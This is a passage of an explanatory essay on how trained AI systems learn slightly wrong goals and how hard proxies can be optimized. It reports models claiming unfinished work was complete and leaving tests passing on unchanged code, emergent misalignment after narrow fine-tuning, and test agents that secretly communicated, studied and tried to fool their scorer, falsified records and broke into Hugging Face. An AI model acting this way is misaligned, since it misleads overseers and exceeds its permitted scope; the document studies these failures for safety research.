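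Goals from the first stage of training often lasted through the second. An agent still valued the colour or shape of its first goal after training on a second goal that lacked that feature. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned less about the second goal's new feature.

Brown and Young's model of this process shows why. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of a value for its shape and a value for its colour. Training raises the goal object's value to a fixed level, say 6, with two thirds of any increase going to shape and one third to colour. An agent trained to reach a red cross ends up valuing crosses at 4 and red at 2. If its next goal is a black cross, that object is already worth 4, so training adds only 2 more, raising crosses to about 5.3 and black to about 0.7. The agent still values red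 three times as much as black, even though its latest training rewarded only black objects.

An agent trained on black crosses alone would give black a value of 2. The first agent learned less in the second stage because its old goal already produced most of the correct behavior, and nothing in the new mazes penalized a preference for red. To remove that preference, developers would need mazes where a red object is the wrong choice.

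The full model uses a single set of 57 numbers for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still gave good predictions for agents with two. This offers some hope of predicting, before training, which near miss a procedure will produce. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order had a fairly small effect. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each procedure, with one type of network and one learning method, and their model assumes that the values of features add together.

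### Classifiers that agree until the test changes

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested how much chance affects language classifiers. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples and in the starting settings of a small final layer.

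On a standard test with new examples of the same kind as the training data, pairs of copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples on average. All 100 copies were right on about two thirds of the examples, and all were wrong on about 5%.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether models understand sentences or rely on a shortcut, which is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. A model can do well on the training data this way, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing would score 50% on the test, and a model that always followed the shortcut would score 0% on the examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

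| Test examples | Lowest of 100 copies | Highest of 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| All examples where shared words mislead | 5% | 55% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% |
| One of the 30 detailed categories | 4% | 76% |

The range of scores on the misleading examples was about 40 times as wide as on the standard test. Even the best copy did only a little better than guessing on them overall, so the copies differed in how much they relied on the shortcut rather than dividing neatly into those that learned it and those that learned the intended rule. Similarly, the weight an assistant gives to accuracy could fall anywhere within a range. The copies performed consistently on most other parts of the harder test, so the training data had determined some of their behavior but not how much they relied on the shortcut.

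More testing on examples of the original kind would not have revealed the difference, and more training on them might not remove it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can stop at many equally attractive points, and that making the results more consistent may require methods with stronger inductive biases. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 copies by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies that handled misleading examples relatively well and those that followed the shortcut occupied separate "basins". A basin is a region of network settings with low training error, and moving from one to another means passing through settings that do worse. Ordinary training moves in small steps that reduce error, so it would probably leave a copy in whichever basin it had reached.

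### Underspecified training

The general name for this problem is *underspecification*. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new examples from the training distribution. Developers usually treat such models as interchangeable, but the models can behave very differently outside that distribution.

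D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people infect others and the number of days D they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, the number of cases grows at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts can determine only that difference. Values of β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 1.2 and D = 1. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 1.5% with the second. They found that the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started. A study of how long patients stay infectious could show which values are right, but more early case counts would barely help.

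The same problem appeared in a real medical task. Researchers built 1,000 models that predict a person's eye pressure from their genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so the models could use different variants from the same group and predict about equally well. The models performed similarly on British people like those in the training data, but their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The correlation between a model's rank in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Picking the model that scored best on British people would therefore have been a poor way to find one that worked well for everyone.

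Image classifiers were just as hard to tell apart by their scores on the usual test. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard network, which averaged 75.9% accuracy with a spread of 0.11 percentage points, and 30 copies of a larger one, which averaged 86.2% with a spread of 0.09. The copies still differed substantially in how well they handled changes that people find easy.

Underspecification is different from a fault in the data. Some skin cancer classifiers learned to rely on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink did predict cancer in the training pictures, so the most accurate model had to use it, and every well-trained model would have the same fault. With underspecification, the data leave open which features a model should use, so models trained in the same way can have different faults.

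Comparing several training runs can help a developer decide what to do. The BERT copies varied, so it could help to train several and keep the one that does best on a harder test. The CoinRun agents made the same mistake in run after run, although the coin and the end of the level earned equal reward. Repeating the training would probably have produced the same mistake, so the developers had to change the levels. To correct a classifier that relies on ink, developers would need pictures without it.

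Developers have to test the network that people will use, even if an earlier one from the same training procedure passed, because tests based on one network's weaknesses can miss those of the next. In a mathematical analysis of very wide, simple networks, D'Amour and colleagues showed that a small change to the inputs could triple one network's error while barely affecting others that did equally well in ordinary conditions. The harmful change depended on the random choices made for that network.

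## Evidence from language models on which goal is learned

Unlike the CoinRun agents, which began training knowing nothing, a current language model comes out of pre-training with many ways of behaving that could fit a new set of examples. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test which of these the model adopts after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples.

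### A narrow lesson that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to messages unrelated to code, such as "I am bored". Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Later groups produced it by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or bad car maintenance advice.

At least two goals fit training data made up of insecure code. The narrow goal is to write insecure code, and the broad one is to behave badly in general. Both produce the expected output on every training example, because every example is about code. Models often learn something closer to the broad goal, even though the narrow one seems to follow more directly from the data.

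Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a training run that would teach a model only the narrow lesson. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters, on risky financial advice. Between runs they varied the learning schedule, which sets the size of each training step. Some schedules shrank the steps smoothly, and others raised and lowered their size in cycles. A different schedule might lead to a solution that fitted the financial examples just as well but left the rest of the model's behaviour intact.

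Zhang and colleagues measured fit by the *training loss*, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting the training answers. Other language models scored the model's answers to questions outside the training data from 0 to 100, once for harmlessness and once for alignment with human values. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower loss and a better score than the other. On a set of 24 questions, the largest difference in score within such a pair was 16 or 17 points. On sets of 200 and 320 questions it was at most about 4 points, so the larger difference was probably due to chance in the small sample.

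No low-loss run appeared to have learned only to give bad financial advice. On the 320 questions, from a benchmark about harmful behaviour, the runs averaged about 22 out of 100 for harmlessness. Runs with a lower loss tended to behave worse outside finance, with a correlation of 0.84 between loss and alignment on those questions. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether all their runs reached the same solution or different ones that all lead to bad behaviour outside finance. They searched with only one model and one dataset, so another way of varying the training might still produce a model that gives bad advice only about finance.

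*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a new schedule would not help. It compared the general and narrow solutions on measures of efficiency and stability and, according to Zhang and colleagues, found the general one much easier to reach. A plausible reason is that the narrow solution requires a model to give risky advice about money and keep its other behavior unchanged, but training only on questions about money never rewards the second part.

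Both lessons fit the same data, and inductive bias seems to favour the more harmful one. This is relevant to the view that inductive bias steers systems away from harmful variants, although it isn't a case of training narrowly missing a developer's goal, because nobody intends either lesson.

Zhang and colleagues also looked inside the models to see why the fault spreads to some questions more than others. A network turns each prompt into long lists of numbers, its *activations*. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for the test questions in much the same directions as those for the training prompts. The shifts matched more closely for questions whose activations already overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. At a middle layer, this earlier overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in how closely the shifts matched, but at the last layer it accounted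 for only 26%. Overlap with random directions accounted for 3% to 4%. On this account, a model extends a new behaviour to whatever resembles the training prompts, unless the training data include varied examples that show where the behaviour should stop.

The bad conduct might also arise without a new goal. Networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*, so fine-tuning may wear away the earlier safety training and let habits from pre-training return. Two of Zhang and colleagues' results give this some support. The fine-tuned models' scores on individual questions correlated with those of the original pre-trained model, though only at about 0.3. Fine-tuning on chemistry answers from an online forum also produced some broad misalignment even when the researchers chose the answers that users had voted highest, though the lowest-voted answers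 produced more.

The harmful answers alone therefore have at least three possible explanations. The model may have taken on a malicious character, as the persona selection model would predict. It may have lost part of its safety training. Or it may give every question the kind of answer it learned to give in fine-tuning. If lost safety training were the full explanation, fine-tuning on good chemistry answers should do as much damage as fine-tuning on bad ones, but it does less. The damage from good answers is still hard to explain by a malicious character.

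### Reading about the values first

If a model's starting point affects which goal it learns, developers can try to change that starting point. In *alignment midtraining*, they train a pre-trained model on a large set of further documents before fine-tuning it into an assistant. The documents describe the rules or motives that should guide the model's later behaviour, and they read like ordinary text instead of conversations with a user. Developers hope that fine-tuning examples which fit several goals will then teach the model the intended one.

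In *Model Spec midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about an AI that follows its specification, the written statement of how its developers want it to behave. Training on these documents first changed what the models learned from later fine-tuning data, and helped them generalize from examples of a single principle to the whole specification. The result matters for near misses because the same fine-tuning examples can teach a model different things depending on its earlier training.

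Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, found the same basic effect and then tried to make it fail. They invented a world of trading ships so that models would have as few associations with it as possible. The model acts as a dispatcher who assigns each trading run to one of several crews. It can pursue profit by choosing the cheapest crew, or it can follow a charter that never mentions cost. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it has the skill and any specialty that the run requires and has completed fewer than three runs that week. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year, with further rules to break ties.

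Separate copies of each model were trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, documents about dispatchers who maximize profit, or unrelated text. Every copy then received the same general training as an assistant, followed by training on 8,192 examples of dispatching. In the ambiguous version of these examples, the right crew under the charter was always also the cheapest, so both goals fit the examples perfectly. In the contaminated version, 164 of the examples (2%) showed the dispatcher acting on the goal that the documents had *not* described. In every test case, the two goals required different crews.

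The table gives the results for the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, which has 110 billion parameters and was trained on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents.

| Goal in the documents | Dispatching examples | Test choices that followed the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

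When the examples were ambiguous, the documents largely determined which goal the model learned. A few conflicting examples removed most of this effect. The pattern held in two smaller models and when the amount of reading varied.

Baines and colleagues treat this as brittleness, but the contaminated training data is no longer ambiguous. When 2% of the examples favour profit, the profit goal fits every example and the charter fits only 98%. The other 8,028 examples fit both goals, so only the 164 that favour profit are evidence about which goal is right. If the documents made the charter a million times as likely as profit, and a profit-seeking dispatcher were 20 times as likely as a charter-following one to produce each conflicting example, five such examples would reverse the odds. Real training doesn't follow this calculation exactly, but it shows how a small amount of direct evidence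 can outweigh a strong starting preference. This is still a practical problem for developers, because any large fine-tuning dataset is likely to contain a few examples that reward the wrong thing.

The contaminated models acted as if they gave some weight to the charter and some to cost, rather than simply switching goals. By the standard of either set of documents, that is a misweighted goal. The charter's crew usually cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest, and Baines and colleagues varied this price. Models that had read about the charter and then trained on ambiguous examples kept choosing its crew as the price rose. After contamination, they chose it much less often at higher prices.

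The contaminated and uncontaminated models were hard to tell apart in conversation. Both could state the charter's clauses, and they endorsed following it at about the same rate. They differed only in cases where following the charter cost money. A developer who asked the models about their values would have learned what they had read, but very little about how they would act.

Other experiments tested whether documents could supply part of a goal that the examples left out. Baines and colleagues divided the charter into seven clauses and fine-tuned models on examples in which only five of them mattered. The examples all followed the charter, but a model could get every one right while ignoring the other two clauses. GLM-4.5-Air then followed those two clauses 53% of the time if it had read about the charter and 19% if it hadn't. For Gemma-3-27B, a smaller model, the figures were 37% and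 26%. The gains were even smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them.

A second invented setting gave a worse result. Models read documents about "Python 4", a fictional version of Python in which, for example, every line ends with a double semicolon. Fine-tuning on solutions that used four of the new rules made the models follow those four more often, but four other rules from the same documents less often. Perhaps a model learns that a rule doesn't apply when it is fine-tuned on solutions that never use that rule.

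The kind of fine-tuning also mattered. The dispatching examples gave models a correct choice to copy. In a further experiment with another model, Baines and colleagues replaced copying with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous cases. Reading the charter raised the rate of charter choices by 34% with copying, but by only 8% with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, and in the latter case the model mostly chose the cheapest crew. Versions that wrote out their reasoning sometimes recalled the charter word for word and still chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether these models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them. Comparing prices is also easier than applying the charter, so reinforcement learning may have led the model to the easier way of earning the reward.

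Results from the large developers are mixed. Baines and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which training a model on documents about its constitution, a statement of its guiding principles, improved its conduct in tasks unlike those in its training, and the improvement could survive reinforcement learning. They also cite work at OpenAI in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during later reasoning training. Their own experiments used a few model families, one main setting and mostly a single training run per condition. Baines and colleagues expect that the leading companies have better methods than the public ones used in these experiments.

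Even the best result is consistent with several goals. A dispatcher that picks the charter's crew 90% of the time might care about sharing work fairly, which is roughly the idea behind the charter. It might instead follow whatever rulebook it has read about, or imitate the dispatchers in its documents. These goals would lead to different choices if the charter were amended to be unfair, but none of the tests included such a change.

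### Predicting which values move together

Developers would like to know the side effects of training before they do it. Even training in a good trait can have bad ones: researchers have found that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured such side effects using 66 values drawn from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. They trained separate copies of four openly available base models, with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time. They trained some copies on pairs of answers in which one expressed the value better, and others on sample answers that expressed it. Their main comparison covers the 49 values for which they had enough data to use both methods.

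They tested each copy on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. They measured the effect of training on one value by how much it closed the gap between the model's earlier rate of acting on another value and 100%. If a model acted on honesty in 50% of the relevant scenarios before training on courtesy and in 60% afterwards, the effect would be 0.2, because training closed 10 of the remaining 50 percentage points. A fall from 50% to 40% would count as −0.2.

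Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects without doing the training. One approach compares the written descriptions of the values, on the theory that training on one value should strengthen others that sound like it. Another has the base model produce answers that support a value and answers that oppose it, and represents the value by the average difference between the model's activations on the two sets. Two values count as close if their differences point in similar directions.

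Comparing descriptions barely predicted the actual effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods based on activations reached 0.45. No method of this type could have exceeded about 0.89, because these methods measure how close two traits are, which is the same in both directions, while training on courtesy may affect honesty more than training on honesty affects courtesy.

So a developer who judges two values nearly the same by reading them learns very little about whether a model will treat them alike. Nearness in ingredients has this weakness because a goal can contain everything the developers wrote down, in words they would accept, and still bring along values they never thought to connect with it.

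The same measurements also helped predict how firmly a model holds its values. Liu and colleagues trained 64 versions of Qwen-3-8B, each on a different set of six values. They then inserted a response that violated those values into each version's conversations, as if the model had given it, and checked whether the model continued in that direction. Models whose six values were closer together by the activation measure were better at resisting this, with a correlation of 0.43. The closeness of the values' descriptions had no significant relationship with resistance.

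A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranking of effects, so the method can help developers decide where to look for side effects but can't rule any out. It also predicts which of two actions a model will choose, but not why. A model that became more honest because honest answers please graders would score the same as one that values honesty for its own sake, unless some scenarios led the two to choose differently.

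### Assistants that try to look successful

In these experiments, researchers choose the rival goals in advance, but with deployed systems they have to infer the goals from behaviour. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, does this for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It rests mostly on one researcher's experience of giving the models long and difficult tasks.

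The models often left parts of a task undone and claimed to have finished. They played down problems in their work, and on very hard tasks they sometimes cheated without making that clear. In one case, Opus 4.5 had to convert a program to a different way of running its tasks. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because nothing they checked had changed, and in its report the model described the leftover code as a way of keeping the program compatible. In another case, a model built a set of test questions, some of which gave away part of their solution. It showed a tidy sample without mentioning the flaw, then named it as soon as the researcher asked whether there were any problems.

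Doing a task well and appearing to do it well earn the same reward when the grader can check the work, but their rewards can differ when checking is hard. Redwood Research found most of the problems in hard-to-check tasks, and it suspects that the main cause is how developers grade them in reinforcement learning. If graders reward work that only looks finished, the goal of appearing to do well fits training better than the intended goal does, as with the coding assistant and its faulty tests.

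The essay calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and labels the idea speculative. Its evidence is compatible with at least three explanations:

- The models have one general goal, which is to appear successful.
- They have a patchwork of narrower habits that training rewarded, such as avoiding failed tests, stopping early and describing results favourably.
- They are simply not capable enough to notice what they have left out.

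Redwood Research leans towards the patchwork explanation, at least for most of the behaviour. It doubts that the models have a coherent hidden goal or sabotage their work on purpose.

The models' answers to direct questions help to choose between these explanations. When the researcher asked a model whether it had completed all of its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. Inability is a poor explanation, since the model could identify the gap when prompted. A single goal of looking successful doesn't explain the admission well either, because a system with that goal would have some reason to keep claiming success unless it expected the user to check. Two separate habits, writing favourable reports and answering direct questions truthfully, would produce both behaviours. Opus 4.5 also tended to stop just before it ran out of room for more text, which looks like a narrow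 habit of finishing in time.

Only a general goal, like that of the fitness-seekers in the behavioral selection model, is likely to lead to new kinds of misconduct. A patchwork of habits, like the model's kludges, should weaken as developers correct the training that produced each habit. Redwood Research estimated a roughly 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks of comparable difficulty. But it thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks that even experts find hard to judge, because companies can't correct behaviour they don't detect.

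It also warns that this kind of correction could favour something worse. Companies prefer training methods that produce systems that behave well in use. If training still rewards cheating, the combination favours systems that cheat in training and behave well afterwards. A schemer would do this, but other systems might too.

The essay is limited as evidence because the tasks it describes were harder and less typical than most people's tasks, it has no systematic measurements, and it mainly covers two models from one company.

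### What OpenAI's agents were after

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' motives on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, along with the messages the agents sent each other.

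OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Because of a mistake in the test, many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. These tasks were distinguishing situations. An agent that wants to solve a task and one that wants a passing score may act the same when the task can be solved, but only the second has a reason to keep going by other means when it can't.

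The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the hacking. They kept going because they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the answers. They put much of their joint effort into learning how the scorer worked and how to fool it, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive was to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. In a short summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents also gave this reason most often in their reasoning. Their other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks and gaining access to shared equipment or passwords.

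The finding rules out the simplest near miss, a goal of producing the right answer, because the agents already had the answers. Their behavior fits a goal of getting a passing score much better. More precisely, the goal was to satisfy the scorer they imagined, since OpenAI's test did not check how agents had found their answers and they could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

Wanting a passing score for oneself doesn't explain all of the agents' behaviour, though. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, and joined partly because they tended to help the other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. They often had little to lose, because the organisers looked for volunteers who had little time left or no remaining hope of a pass that looked legitimate. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have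 no reason to help even with nothing to lose. So the experiments suggest some further motive but reveal little about how strong it was.

Another possibility is that the model learned a habit of persistence. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. An agent that pursues any assigned objective past every obstacle would have behaved much like one that cares specifically about scores. The two would behave differently only on work that nobody scores.

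The records contain little sign of a long-term plan against people. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and when they tried to falsify their own records, their stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. The agents also seemed to assume that the scorer would not read their reasoning, so they had less reason to disguise it. But written reasoning is not a complete account of what drives a system. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read many of the records, and they could not run the main model themselves.

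Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, so they can't say whether training rewarded it. OpenAI has said that its agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. If cheating through them earned reward, the reward favoured the wrong goal, and developers would need to correct the scoring. If it didn't, the agents extended an ordinary wish to pass tests to a situation that their training had left open, and correct scoring alone would not have prevented the attack.

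## Evidence on how hard a proxy can be optimized before it fails

A developer who knew that a system had learned a slightly wrong goal would still need to know how hard the system could pursue it before the results turned bad, and whether they would worsen slowly enough for anyone to notice. Researchers have mostly studied this in training, where they can choose the proxy. They reward a system with an imperfect score, let it optimize that score harder and harder, and track the true objective. These experiments reveal little about which goal a system ends up with, but the relationship they measure between optimizing the proxy and achieving the true objective is the same for a system that has the proxy as its own goal.

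### Choosing the best of many

Suppose an assistant writes several replies, a program scores them, and the assistant sends the one with the highest score. The replies' true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is the true quality plus an independent error that follows the same curve. Across all replies, score and quality have a correlation of 0.71.

If the assistant picks the highest-scoring of 10 replies, that reply has an average score of 2.18 and an average quality of 1.09. With 10,000 replies, the averages are 5.45 and 2.72. The wider search finds a better reply, but the score overrates it by an average of 2.72 points instead of 1.09. The correlation between score and quality also falls to 0.30 among the top 1% of replies by score, because those replies have similar scores and most of the difference in their quality is unrelated to the score.

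*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general formula. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves, the share of a high score that is real quality equals the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. That share is one half in this example and one tenth in the earlier example, where errors were spread three times as widely as values. Noise of this kind makes the results of a search worse than their scores suggest, but it never makes the search harmful.

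A different kind of error, rare but large, can remove all the benefit of the search. Suppose the score is exact for 999 replies in 1,000, but a fault adds a random amount between 20 and 1,000 points to the remaining one. The table gives the average quality of the reply the assistant sends.

| Replies to choose from | If the score were perfect | With bell-curve errors | With rare large faults |
|---|---|---|---|
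| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | about 0 |

With 10 replies, there is a 99% chance that none contains a fault, and the faulty score does better than the noisy one. With 10,000 replies, about ten contain faults, and the assistant sends the one with the largest bonus, which is no better on average than a reply picked at random. A developer who tested both scores on small batches would have chosen the faulty one, even though it does worse on large batches.

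### Light and heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when each outcome occurs. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Bell-curve errors are light-tailed, and the rare faults act like a heavy tail. The paper proves that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, optimizing harder raises true value without limit. If the errors have a much heavier tail than true value does, keeping only options above an ever higher score brings their average true value back to what it was before selection.

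Heavy tails also weaken the penalties that keep a system near its original policy. Developers usually measure the distance from that policy by *KL divergence*. They calculate how many times more likely each action is under the new policy than under the original, take the natural logarithm, and average the result over the new policy's actions, which gives a distance in nats. Choosing the best of 10 replies moves a policy by about 1.4 nats, and choosing the best of 10,000 by about 8.2.

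Now suppose that the chance of an error above x is 1 in x², so an error above 1,000 occurs once in a million replies. A policy that raises this chance to 1% adds about 10 points or more to its average score and moves by only 0.08 nats. Raising the chance of an error above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 adds at least as much and moves the policy by only 0.00015 nats. In either case, at least 99% of its replies are as good or bad as before, so true value hardly changes. The χ² measure that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend works better here because it is about 100 in both cases, but it would also shrink toward zero if the tail were heavy enough.

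Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, networks that developers train to predict human preferences and then use to score a chatbot's output. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot roughly followed a bell curve. An automated search for text with extreme scores also found none that would be useful to exploit. The chatbot was so unlikely to write the best text from the search that using it 1% of the time would move the policy by more than 13 nats, for a gain of less than 0.03 points. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and Kwa and colleagues warn that later sources of reward may have heavy tails, since these are common in areas such as financial returns.

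Light tails are reassuring only if the errors are independent of quality. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the score is exact for very good and very bad replies but has errors with a standard deviation of 2 for replies within one point of average. The score looks unbiased because the errors average zero at every level of quality. A score of 10 could come from a reply ten standard deviations above average, or from a near-average reply with an error of about nine points, or 4.5 standard deviations. The near-average reply is far more likely. As the required score rises, nearly all the replies that reach it are within one point of average.

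### How true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues tested proxy optimization in language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's preferences. They then optimized against each proxy, both by picking the best of n replies and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

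The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and R the gain in gold score. The formulas that fitted best were

best of n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

where α describes the early gains, β describes how strongly they erode, and both depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold scores well.

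Both formulas describe a gradual loss. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, choosing the best of 10 replies gains 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 replies, is still 1.16 with 60,000, and falls to zero only at about 200 billion. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain reaches zero when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning is the greater worry in practice because it changes the policy step by step and can move it much further from its starting point.

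Larger proxies and more preference data made the decline milder. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. In this experiment, then, a more capable system did not exploit the proxy's errors any sooner. But Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, and they warn that the formulas may fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

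Independent noise can't explain the fall, since it would only slow the rise. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to features, such as length, that indicated quality in the proxy's training data but stopped doing so further from that data. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar view. The reward models they measured had light tails, so the most likely reason for the fall is that the errors depend on quality.

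The pattern also appears in methods that train a system directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

### More data and newer models

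In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) made the newest measurements of how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then selected the best of up to 8,192 replies to new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score it reached at any level of selection.

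That peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This rule accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation, and it held when random noise reversed a third of the preferences. For the smallest proxies, the logarithm without the square root fitted about as well, but growth is very slow under either rule.

Aouad and colleagues also derive the rule from a simple model. Comparisons provide information only about the replies they include, so a system that relies on them can do no better than find the best of those replies. The best of n draws from a bell curve improves only with the square root of log n. In the example above, a thousandfold wider search raised the best quality from 1.54 to 3.85. In this model, the distance a policy can usefully move grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With a thousand times as much data, the policy can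 usefully move about 7 nats further, and a developer who lets it go beyond that risks optimizing the proxy's errors. The experiments selected among existing replies without training a new policy, and again used a model in place of people.

Updating the proxy with fresh data during training can also delay the fall. Gao and colleagues calculated that replacing the proxy k times at equal intervals would add β × d × log k to the final gold score, if the formula's coefficients stayed the same. But a later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes gains that shrink with each round of retraining. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy that learned only from an expert model's numerical scores agreed with the expert again after every update, but the system over-optimized it within 200 training steps each time. A proxy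 that also learned from the expert's written feedback lasted longer.

### Reward models that agree until it matters

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a developer who can't observe the true reward can judge a proxy by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size by pre-training five copies of a network that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuning each copy five times. On new examples like those used in training, the models were almost equally accurate. For one summarization task, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a spread of 0.8 percentage points.

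The reward models disagreed once anyone optimized against them. Two models from different pre-training runs chose different winners from 16 candidate replies more than half the time. Models from other runs scored the winning reply much lower than the model that chose it, and this gap remained in larger models. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially when the penalty for moving away from the original policy was weak. D'Amour and colleagues found the same underspecification in image and medical classifiers, but here the system's own training pushes it toward the inputs on which the reward models differ.

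Developers can use disagreement among reward models as a warning that the proxy is failing, without access to the true reward. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models in several ways, including lowering the score where the models disagreed. The combinations were more robust than single models, and they worked best when the five came from different pre-training runs. But they failed where all five had learned the same mistake from the same data, which averaging can't correct. Systems trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained to be helpful overused stock formats.

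### Where the decline begins

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains the turning point geometrically. Like Skalse and colleagues' theorem, it treats each reward function as a direction in the space of possible behaviours, and it adds that the available policies fill only a limited region of that space. Training on a proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches the edge of the region. The true reward rises along the way if the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true one. At the edge, the policy can only move along the boundary, and raising the proxy further may lower the true reward.

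Suppose the assistant whose intended goal is 3 × accuracy + pleasantness instead gives both attributes a weight of 1. Each point of accuracy takes two units of effort, each point of pleasantness takes one, and 30 units are available. Starting from an accuracy of 2 and a pleasantness of 2, the assistant improves both equally until it runs out of effort at 10 each. This raises the intended score from 8 to 40. The assistant then trades accuracy for pleasantness until it reaches an accuracy of 0 and a pleasantness of 30, which raises its own score from 20 to 30 but lowers the intended score from 40 to 30. If it gave accuracy any weight above 2 and kept pleasantness at 1, it would instead move to an accuracy of 15 and a pleasantness of 0, which is the best reply by the intended goal.

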